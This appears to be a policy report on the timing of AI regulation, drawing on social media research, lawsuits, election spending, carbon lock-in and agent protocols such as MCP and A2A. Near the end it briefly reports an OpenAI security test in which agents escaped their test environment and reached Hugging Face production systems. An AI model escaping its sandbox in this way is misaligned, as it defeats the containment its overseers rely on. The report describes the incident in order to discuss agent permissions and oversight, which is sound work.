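Facebook opened to one group of US colleges after another between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022), the best-known study of social media's effect on mental health, matched its arrival at 775 colleges with a long-running student health survey and compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it.

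Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The study equates this with a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. At a college with 10,000 students, that would be 200 more students with depression. The effect was stronger among students, such as those who lived off campus, who might compare themselves unfavourably with others.

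Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, took the study seriously but was not convinced. Facebook reached elite universities first and many community colleges last, and students at the first group of colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect. Without that group, the estimate falls to 0.059 and is no longer statistically significant. Braghieri and colleagues replied that removing the group could hide a real effect, because its students had used Facebook the longest and may have been more vulnerable.

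*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the question, with more than 35,000 adults before the 2020 US election. Some participants left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the others for one. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, though the Instagram result was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. An improvement of 0.060 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

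If the trap is real, experiments like this may understate the harm, because someone who quits the platform while their friends stay is still left out of what those friends do there. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could differ if many people left at once.

Researchers also disagree about how much proof a government needs before it acts. Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* that a government should act if harm is more likely than not, because children lose little by waiting until 16 to use social media. They separate the question of whether the platforms are safe now from the harder question of whether they caused the decline in teenagers' mental health in the 2010s, and conclude on both that social media does serious harm. Some of their evidence concerns direct harms, which are much less disputed. In one of Instagram's internal surveys,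 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week.

In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) warn that policies based on overstated evidence can fail or do harm. They compared 2023 and 2024 reports by three US bodies. The Surgeon General's office wanted tighter limits on children's access to social media, while the National Academies found that the research did not show that it changed adolescent health across the population. Less than 1% of the three reports' sources overlapped.

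The argument over whether social media harms children continues despite more data. A review of 153 studies that followed children over time found correlations of 0.09 to 0.21 between social media use and problems such as depression, according to HealthDay's *digital media tied to risks for child adolescent mental health and development* (2026). Social media use therefore accounts for roughly 1% to 4% of the differences between children in these problems. One critic told the Science Media Centre (2026) that even these weak correlations were probably overestimates.

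It seems likely that the average effect on mental health is small but that some young people suffer serious harm. Researchers still disagree two decades after Facebook opened to the public, so a government that waited for them to agree would not yet have acted. Braghieri and colleagues published their study in 2022, using survey answers from 2008 or earlier. An earlier study might also have missed the effect. In a comment below the critique, Eckles quotes the economist Scott Cunningham, who noted that the same data show no effect when analyzed with the method most researchers used until recently.

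### What late action has achieved

The European Union adopted two broad laws in 2022. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The Digital Markets Act limits how dominant firms can combine personal data, and requires WhatsApp to work with other messaging services that request it. Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €200 million under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025. It issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025. Neither fine is large relative to the size of the company.

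The Digital Services Act worked much faster on a new product. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case within weeks, TikTok suspended the rewards, and by August it had promised never to bring them back in the EU. Although the law came too late to shape TikTok's main app, it stopped this feature before many people had begun to rely on it.

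The United States had less success in trying to reverse an old decision. In 2020 the FTC sued to make Facebook (now Meta) sell Instagram and WhatsApp. By then Instagram had more than a billion users. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The FTC had to show that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the case, not when it bought its rivals, and the judge found that TikTok and YouTube now competed with it. He also found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at friends' posts. The FTC has appealed. Delay had made its case harder to win. Supporters of waiting can point out that strong competition arrived without a breakup, but competition from TikTok did not free students from the trap.

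Australia acted directly on users' habits by requiring major platforms, since 10 December 2025, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Parliament passed the law in about a week in November 2024. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed families before the ban and three months after it began. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Half of those who still had one said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had listed their age as 16 or over. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing.

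A separate, less encouraging study of 408 adolescents found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months, some through fake or borrowed accounts, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Social Media Today reported that the platforms had by then removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts, and some accounts were probably inactive.

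The share of parents who didn't know their child had recently used social media also rose from 23% to 33%, an unintended effect. The psychologist Candice Odgers predicts that bans will push children towards less regulated sites and let platforms "off the hook", according to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*.

The more hopeful sign is a change in what children believe about one another. The share who agreed that most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. Fear of missing out helps keep children on social media, so these beliefs may matter more than the early account figures. But eSafety had no comparison group in another country, so other causes could explain part of the change.

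American courts moved more quickly than Congress. Section 230 protects platforms from most claims over what users post, so plaintiffs argued instead that the companies had designed their products badly. On 25 March 2026, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge refused in June to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, and Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). In August the New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people (Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

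The largest result came on 26 August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). This ended a federal trial before Zuckerberg could testify. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported that Meta also settled with a teenager during another trial in October. Settlements don't prove that the platforms caused the harm, and they leave fewer questions for juries.

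The settlement is roughly equal to Meta's average monthly revenue in 2025, so it is large enough to influence design decisions but too small to threaten the company. It came too late for many users. Someone who joined Instagram at 13 in 2012 was about 27 when Meta settled.

Late action on social media has gone furthest where the victims are children and someone can set a rule for a whole group. By early 2026, for example, 34 US states had restricted phones in schools. Late action has done much less about market power and the collection of personal data, which are closer to structural risks because their harms are hard to trace to individual victims.

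### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI is spreading faster than social media did. Facebook took about four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million in about two months. If research on ChatGPT took as long as the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges, the equivalent paper would appear in 2040.

Market concentration works differently in AI than in social media. A person can change chatbots without persuading friends to follow, so the social trap may be weaker. But firms and students may still use AI because they fear falling behind others who do, even if they would prefer that nobody used it for certain tasks. There are several strong AI developers, though few companies can afford to train the most capable models. Merger rules may also miss deals like Microsoft's in 2024, when it hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection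 and licensed its technology without buying the company.

Most social media users pay nothing, and platforms earn money by selling their attention to advertisers. Many AI customers pay, which gives developers a stronger reason to offer something useful and gives large buyers some influence over contracts. Those buyers could also lose money if a new rule interrupted the service, so they may resist it more than teenagers resist an age limit. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, so the difference between the two industries may shrink.

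Governments mostly used social media to communicate with the public, so they could regulate it without disrupting their own work. They are buying AI for use in that work, which gives them more to lose from restricting their suppliers. In 2025, for example, the US Defense Department awarded four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Of these differences, speed and government use make waiting more dangerous for AI than it was for social media. Paying customers and easier switching could make problems less difficult to correct late, at least for individuals.

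### What the record means for timing

The history partly supports acting early. Blocking the Instagram purchase in 2012 would have been far simpler than undoing it in 2025, although nobody knows whether an independent Instagram would have been safer. But early rules can also stay in place long after the technology has changed, as Section 230 and the age limit of 13 have. If the age law had required a review every five years, as the Montreal Protocol does every four, Congress would have had to reconsider the limit in 2003, before Facebook existed, and again in 2008, when most teenagers still had no smartphone.

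Two decades of use did not settle how much harm the platforms do, which weakens the case for waiting. Preparing legislation to pass in a crisis also looks unreliable. The Cambridge Analytica scandal led to a $5 billion fine but no federal privacy law, even after a detailed bill was ready, while Australia passed its ban without a disaster to prompt it. The court cases weaken the strongest fear of people who want safeguards first, since a very rich company couldn't prevent the lawsuits. They also suggest that the right to sue is a safeguard worth protecting. The age law's "actual knowledge" test was a sensitive point where a few words had a large effect, but they pushed platforms in the wrong direction.

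Australia's later surveys will help show whether late rules can undo a habit. If account ownership keeps falling as enforcement tightens, and fewer children feel they are missing out, the trap is probably weakening. If ownership returns to its old level, the law has not broken the habit. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye are considering similar restrictions. If the restrictions begin at different times, researchers could compare the countries as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges.

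Researchers could repeat the student experiment with AI now. They could ask students how much they would need to be paid to stop using AI for coursework while their classmates kept using it, and how much they would pay for the whole class to stop. They could then ask employees and competing firms similar questions. If many people would pay for everyone to stop, high usage is poor evidence that AI makes them better off, and the case for setting shared limits before more people feel they have to use it is stronger.

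## Whether people and firms that depend on AI block reform

Many of the students who used TikTok would have paid for everyone on campus to leave it, so people don't necessarily defend a technology because they use it. But a firm or town that earns its income from a technology may defend it. If AI is creating more such firms and towns every year, delaying reform will add to its opponents as well as make it more expensive.

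### How benefits create defenders

Policy feedback occurs when a policy or practice creates groups who then defend or attack it. Pierson explained the idea in a 1993 article, *When Effect Becomes Cause*. A programme gives people money or powers that they can use to protect it, and shapes what they think they are owed. Andrea Campbell later traced this process in Social Security, the US public pension. In the 1950s, older Americans were less politically active than younger adults. As their pensions grew, they became one of the most active groups, and many wrote to Congress when it considered cuts.

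Small groups also organise more easily than large ones when each member has more at stake. Suppose that each year a rule on AI pricing would save 50 million customers $5 each and cost ten suppliers $20 million each. The customers would gain $250 million and the suppliers would lose $200 million, so the rule is worth having. But a supplier could sensibly spend millions fighting it, while few customers would give up an afternoon to campaign for a saving of $5.

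The same process can undo a reform. In 1988 Congress expanded health insurance for older people and taxed the better-off among them to pay for it. The tax began before most of the benefits did, and the people who owed it protested so strongly that Congress repealed the law the next year.

*Reforms at Risk* (Eric Patashnik, 2008) examines what happens to reforms after they pass. When Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the agency that had controlled fares and routes. Airlines then built new networks, and soon few still needed the old system. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes in return for lower rates, but the same committees and lobbyists remained and gradually opened new ones. A 1996 law was meant to gradually end farmers' dependence on subsidies, but when crop prices fell two years later, Congress sent emergency payments, and by 2002 it had restored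 much of the old support. Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the arrangements that supported the old policy and lead people to invest in the new one.

### Carbon lock-in

Fossil fuels are the most complete precedent for firms, infrastructure and institutions growing together. Gregory Unruh coined the term "carbon lock-in" in a 1999 doctoral thesis to describe how this combination keeps cleaner energy out. Car dependence is an example. From 1956 the US government put fuel taxes into a fund for building highways, so more driving paid for more roads, which encouraged more driving. Oil companies, carmakers and road builders gained a reason to protect the arrangement, though none had designed all of it.

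Long-lived equipment prolongs the problem. In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues calculated that the world's existing power stations, factories, vehicles and other equipment would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over their normal lifetimes. The emissions limit for keeping warming to 1.5°C was then thought to be 420 to 580 billion tonnes, so meeting it would have meant retiring some equipment early, at its owners' or the public's expense.

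Countries can still stop using a fuel they depend on. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024. Gas plants and wind farms could replace coal, and a carbon tax made coal power unprofitable. But most British coal mines had closed decades earlier, so there were few miners left to resist.

Some AI equipment is easier to abandon than a coal plant, because chips become outdated within several years while a coal plant can run for 40. But the buildings, power lines and gas plants that serve data centres last much longer than chips, and their owners will want customers for them even if today's AI companies fail.

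### What AI money achieved in the 2026 elections

Developers and investors are the best-organised group so far. Much of their election money goes through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress before the November 2026 midterms, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

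Two networks on opposite sides led the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It has received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm had raised more than $80 million by June, according to *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026), and has received a total of $40 million from Anthropic.

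The table combines Stan's figures with those in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The two sources differ on how much AI groups spent in South Carolina.

| Contest | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1m against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15m for Bores | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
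| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1m to $4.8m for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques was nominated but lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation: $612,000 against Buckhout in November | Buckhout was nominated but lost in November |

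The New York primary was a poor result for both networks. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. But Lasher had co-sponsored the same law and supported a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). A lawyer for Encode AI, which campaigns for regulation, told Axios that the attacks had lifted Bores from single digits in the polls to near victory. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) similarly argued that the cryptocurrency industry's election methods don't work for AI. However, pro-safety groups had spent $19 million supporting Bores, according to Fortune (2026), so it is hard to know how much the attacks helped him.

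Leading the Future then became more cautious. Sledge found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that only 5% of direct spending by AI groups had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's advertisements often didn't mention AI, and Koltai found that groups it funded praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and a Republican in Texas for belonging to that movement.

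These losses don't prove that voters were punishing AI companies, because it was a good year for Democrats and most of the losing candidates in these contests were Republicans. White's most striking figures, $74.7 million spent on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side, combine AI and cryptocurrency spending. About $64 million of the losing money was cryptocurrency spending on one Ohio race.

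Win rates, by contrast, can overstate an industry's influence on elections. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that industry groups give small sums to candidates who are nearly certain to win. Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Donating to a safe candidate doesn't change the result, but it may make the winner more willing to take a lobbyist's call.

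Technology companies did much better in California. They and their investors spent at least $50 million on races for the state legislature, mostly on moderate Democrats, and almost all of their favoured candidates won, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). In one district the labour leader Ada Briceño led in her own polling until outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting a rival. Meta and Google supplied some of this money. So did the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, who also funded a group that favours AI regulation, so the spending was not purely an effort to block AI rules. Spending probably has more effect in these races because voters know little about the candidates.

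Lobbying attracts even less attention. In 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia opposed a proposal to make American chip companies serve domestic buyers before selling to China, and Congress left the proposal out of that year's defence bill. But AI companies can also lose in Congress. The same year, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

### Towns, suppliers and business customers

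Data centres give local governments a direct interest in AI because they bring investment, construction jobs and property tax. A few places already rely on them. A 2024 study for Virginia's legislature found that they supplied up to 31% of local revenue in the counties and cities where the industry was well established. A council that relies on this revenue would have to raise other taxes or cut services if the industry shrank. Electricity companies that have built plants for data centres would also lose money. Construction unions often support new projects.

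But most places are deciding before they have any such income. On 3 November voters considered 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). They worried about water, electricity, noise and land. Ohio, which already has more than 200 data centres, held 21 of the votes. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building more.

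Some of this opposition has reached state government. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine both want to pause data centre construction, and that Democrats won control of the Georgia commission that regulates electricity companies. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a tax exemption for data centres that is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion.

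This is strong evidence that people will organise against AI companies, but weaker evidence that they will support action on structural risk. A town that turns away a data centre protects its water supply, but its residents may keep using AI that runs elsewhere.

There is much less evidence about businesses that have rebuilt their work around AI. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the supermarket group Carrefour, asked the European Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. That November the Commission proposed delaying many of the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. Many of these companies are AI customers rather than developers. But they complained mainly about unclear rules and competitiveness, and a company could make those complaints even if it did not depend on AI.

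### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many people liked for its warmth, with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who wrote, "I cried all morning." Others had practical complaints. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 402, or 27%. Only 6.3% showed both attachment and dependence on the model for work or other tasks.

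The protesters began to resemble a political movement. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed about 11% of a larger collection of posts as collective action and another 10% as discussion of users' rights and AI governance. Many people objected that a company could, without their agreement, remove a tool they had organised their work around.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because most people without a subscription couldn't choose it. The protests delayed the withdrawal by about six months but didn't prevent it. The users wanted OpenAI to keep a product available and weren't asking legislators to block a law.

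*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This could matter for safety if a regulator had to order the withdrawal of a popular model. The protests suggest that users might resist such an order, but a few hundred thousand scattered users would probably have less influence over a legislature than over a company that wanted their subscriptions.

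### Public support for limits

So far, wider use hasn't made Americans comfortable with the pace of AI. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. A year earlier, 60% of adults told the same pollsters they used AI to look for information at least some of the time. If that share hasn't fallen, at least 24% of adults both use AI and think it is developing too fast.

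About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Fewer gave high priority to competing with China, but President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Candidates have noticed the issue. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The project campaigns against large technology companies, so it has a reason to stress the change. Voters also have no obvious party to support on the issue, since 39% told Labow's pollsters they trusted neither party to handle AI well.

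Unions and professional bodies can turn this diffuse concern into specific rules. American dockworkers struck in October 2024 and won a contract that limits automation at ports until 2030. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, with the support of the state's association of social workers. These groups protect the public, their own incomes, or often both. They can also lose, as several union-backed candidates did in California.

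Not all AI companies oppose regulation. When Anthropic (2026) announced its second $20 million donation to Public First Action in July, it called for independent testing, civil penalties and government power to slow or block dangerous models. It barred the group from using either donation to influence elections, but a gift for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns.

David Sacks's charge in November that Amodei's plan amounts to regulatory capture has some merit. If testing cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue could easily absorb the expense, but one with $40 million might close. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chip exports and on copying American models, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. But a company can gain from a rule that also protects the public. The cigarette maker Philip Morris supported the 2009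 law that let the US government regulate tobacco products. Rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising help established brands, but the law also banned most flavoured cigarettes. To judge a proposal, legislators should look at who writes the tests, whether small developers are exempt, and whether the company backing it would have to change its own practices.

### From use to political action

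People who expect dependence on AI to block reform are making three claims that each need their own evidence: that people use AI, that they would suffer without it, and that they will therefore fight limits on it.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI | Number of accounts | How often they use it, and for which tasks |
| They depend on it | They say they couldn't manage without it | Income or output lost when the service stops |
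| They defend it politically | Angry posts | Lobbying, donations or votes against a particular limit, compared with similar people who depend on AI less |

There is strong evidence that people and firms use AI. The evidence that they depend on it is patchy, and how hard it would be to go back to working without it will vary between organisations. Most of the evidence of political action concerns companies that sell AI or invest in it.

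Even real dependence can make people want more regulation. In the 1870s farmers in the American Midwest relied on railways to get their grain to market, and many had no choice of company. They organised through the Grange, a farmers' movement, and persuaded several states to limit what railways and grain warehouses could charge. In the same way, an accountancy firm that can't work without one AI supplier might support rules on prices, notice periods and moving its data, but oppose a rule that made it use less AI. The first kind of rule, like more reliable AI services, would make dependence safer without preserving human skills.

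### Reforms that build their own defenders

Reformers can use policy feedback themselves, most directly through compensation. In 2020 Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038. It promised up to €40 billion for coal regions and €4.35 billion for the companies that ran lignite plants. With compensation settled, the energy company RWE agreed two years later to stop burning coal in western Germany by 2030. Compensation works less well if companies expect it, because they may build more to be paid for closing it. A government could avoid this by paying only for investments made before a fixed date, or by paying workers and towns rather than owners.

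Ownership shares give many more people a reason to defend the industry. Alaska invests part of its oil income in a fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend from it since 1982. When politicians asked voters in 1999 whether they could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, 83% said no. An AI fund might be just as popular, but voters who received AI profits would also have a reason to oppose any limit that reduced those profits. Alaska's fund holds investments from around the world, so the dividend doesn't depend directly on how much oil the state pumps. An AI dividend would need similar protection, or the public could end up opposing limits on the industry.

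A regulator can also try to win supporters by helping people directly. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created after the 2008 crisis, had secured roughly $20 billion in refunds and other relief by the start of 2025. That didn't protect it from the Trump administration, which ordered most of its work to stop that February, or from Congress, which later cut the cap on its funding by almost half. The people it had helped were numerous but scattered, and most would have received one payment and moved on.

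An AI regulator might do better with supporters who deal with it every year. If a law required large employers to train beginners and paid part of the cost, then colleges, trainees and the employers themselves would lose money if it were repealed. Independent evaluators would defend a testing law for the same reason. Companies that had already paid to comply might also defend it, so that less careful rivals couldn't undercut them. These groups would have their own interests, and a profession that was paid to do mandatory reviews might defend them even after they had stopped being useful. A scheduled reassessment would help, provided that the reviewers didn't control it.

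### What this means for timing

This evidence partly supports early action. Voters found it fairly easy to refuse data centres that their towns didn't yet rely on, and carbon lock-in suggests that refusing would be harder after 20 years of tax revenue. The polls strengthen the case for waiting, because support for limits has so far survived the spread of AI. They also strengthen the case for preparing for a crisis, since politicians who have just won office by criticising technology companies may want a bill to vote for. California's elections and Nvidia's lobbying support putting safeguards first, though the midterms make the most pessimistic version of that position, that the public has already lost its bargaining power, hard to defend. Among possible sensitive points, the details of who receives money under a new law seem more promising than most election spending.

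Texas could provide a good test when its legislature meets in January 2027. If it votes on the tax exemption for data centres, researchers could compare legislators of the same party whose districts do and don't receive substantial revenue from them. If those whose districts receive the revenue are much more likely to defend the exemption, local dependence is leading to resistance to reform.

A state bill limiting the use of AI at work would test whether reform gets harder as companies come to depend on AI. Researchers could record how much each affected company relied on AI before the bill was introduced, then track which companies lobbied and what they asked for. If the most dependent companies joined AI suppliers in opposing the bill, and more of them did so each year, delay would be making reform harder. If they mostly stayed out, or asked for protection against their suppliers, legislators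 would have less reason to fear that widespread use will stop them from acting later.

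## Whether early standards for AI agents fix later control

To enforce a law limiting the use of AI at work, a regulator would have to establish which AI agent did something and on whose orders. Technology companies are now deciding whether this will be possible, as they write the common protocols that agents use to operate software and deal with one another.

An agent working for someone has to connect to tools such as calendars and databases, and to find and message agents that other firms run. It also has to prove who it acts for, and sometimes make payments. The people it affects need a record of what it did and a way to stop it. Two open protocols cover most of what agents need to use tools and communicate with each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets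 one agent hand work to another.

### Booking a flight through another firm's agent

Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to book a flight from Boston to London for under $600, and the assistant passes the job to a travel company's booking agent.

The assistant first checks the traveller's calendar through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The calendar service refuses the first request and directs the assistant to an authorization server. Once the traveller approves access in a browser, that server gives the assistant a token, a digital pass with broad permissions such as reading files. Under MCP's *Authorization* (2026) specification, the token works only for the calendar service. But authorization is optional in MCP, so a service can skip all of this.

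Next, the assistant downloads the booking agent's "card" from a fixed address on the travel company's website. The card lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how callers must log in. The company can sign the card cryptographically, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but the assistant's owner still has to decide whether to trust the company.

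The assistant then sends its request in ordinary language and usually gets back a task number, which it can use to follow or cancel the work. According to A2A's documentation, these messages don't identify the user or the calling agent. The travel company learns who is calling from login credentials sent with the message. The two firms have to arrange these credentials outside the protocol, and the credentials may identify only the company behind the assistant, not the traveller.

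The booking agent searches an airline's system through MCP, using the travel company's own account. It finds only a non-refundable ticket, so it pauses and asks for approval. A2A has a standard way to do this, and the request can pass back through several agents until it reaches a person. But as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out, A2A doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. A2A has no standard field to distinguish "buy this ticket for $580" from "buy whatever you like".

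Payment happens outside A2A. With Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the traveller's approval is a signed mandate for this purchase only, and the traveller gets a receipt, according to *Provable Authority* (2026). OpenAI and Stripe have their own checkout protocol, and Visa has a protocol that identifies agents to merchants.

If the ticket turns out to be for London, Ontario, the assistant can't cancel the task, because A2A allows cancellation only before a task is complete. Contracts, card rules and consumer law would determine who bears the loss.

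| Stage | Identity | Permission | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the calendar (MCP) | The account holder and the app, if the service requires a login | Broad categories of access | No record |
| Sending the request (A2A) | Optional signature from the travel company; the caller's login is separate | Each company sets its own rules | No record |
| Approving the ticket (A2A) | Depends on how each firm handles approvals | A record of the request, but no standard record of its limits | No record |
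| Paying (Agent Payments Protocol) | The user's signed mandate | What the user agreed to buy | Evidence for a dispute, but no rule on who pays |

### Proposals for identity and delegation

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) proposed a much fuller system. Each running copy of an agent could have its own identifier, linked to certificates about its properties and to a person or company that answers for it. Other people wouldn't necessarily see who that was, but an authorised body could look it up when necessary, as with a car's number plate. Chan and colleagues also want people to be able to block an agent's actions or reverse some of them afterwards.

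Tobin South and colleagues suggested, also in 2025, that developers build delegation on existing login standards. OAuth 2.0 lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password, and OpenID Connect confirms who has logged in. South and colleagues would add credentials for the agent and a signed record of what the user has delegated to it. The airline in the example could then check that the traveller had authorised this agent to spend up to $600 on a flight.

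The systems companies have built so far are more limited. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a November survey, found that MCP and A2A standardise logins and broad permissions, while finer limits remain research proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that companies selling agent platforms increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in its own format. *AI Identity* (2026) found that OAuth works well when a user delegates to one agent but can't handle a chain of agents.

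In November 2026 the Model Context Protocol's developers acknowledged in their roadmap that the protocol's authorization "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", although more and more requests come from agents whose users are absent. Many services rely on long-lived keys that somebody has pasted in. The working group on agent identity was still forming, and the developers had postponed the next version of the protocol from December to 30 March 2027.

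AGNTCY, an open-source project that promotes its own identity service, argues that an agent's permissions should cover one task instead of everything it does. It cites an OpenAI security test in which agents trying to solve a benchmark escaped their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narrower permissions would limit what an agent can do with the access it has been given, but these agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, which a better permission format wouldn't have fixed.

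### Who governs the standards

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, formed the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. MCP was one of the new foundation's first projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), and A2A joined in August 2026. By then the Agentic AI Foundation had 247 member organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Its top tier at launch consisted of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Campus Technology, *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants*, 2025). David Nalley, who chairs its governing board, works for Amazon Web Services (Nalley, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, 2026). No single company controls the Agentic AI Foundation, but its top tier at launch included no consumer group, union or regulator.

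Older standards bodies supply many of the parts of agent standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops the login standards that MCP uses, and one IETF draft proposes a way to carry a user's identity and permission through a chain of A2A agents. AGNTCY uses a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) format for digital credentials that anyone can verify. The OpenID Foundation has proposed a way to show that an agent is acting on a user's behalf, so that it doesn't appear to be the user. *AI Identity* raises doubts about whether the proposed method of asking people for approval could keep up with the number of requests agents make.

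The US standards agency NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative and took public comments on agent identity until April 2026. Its guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that such guidance often influences regulators and government purchasing.

Companies are adopting the protocols quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026, four times the rate at the start of the year. That figure includes repeated and automated downloads, so it is a poor measure of how many people use MCP. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported A2A in April, and the number was about the same in August. Some already depend on it. For example, Huawei uses A2A to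 connect its phone assistant with other companies' apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

### How the internet added missing safeguards

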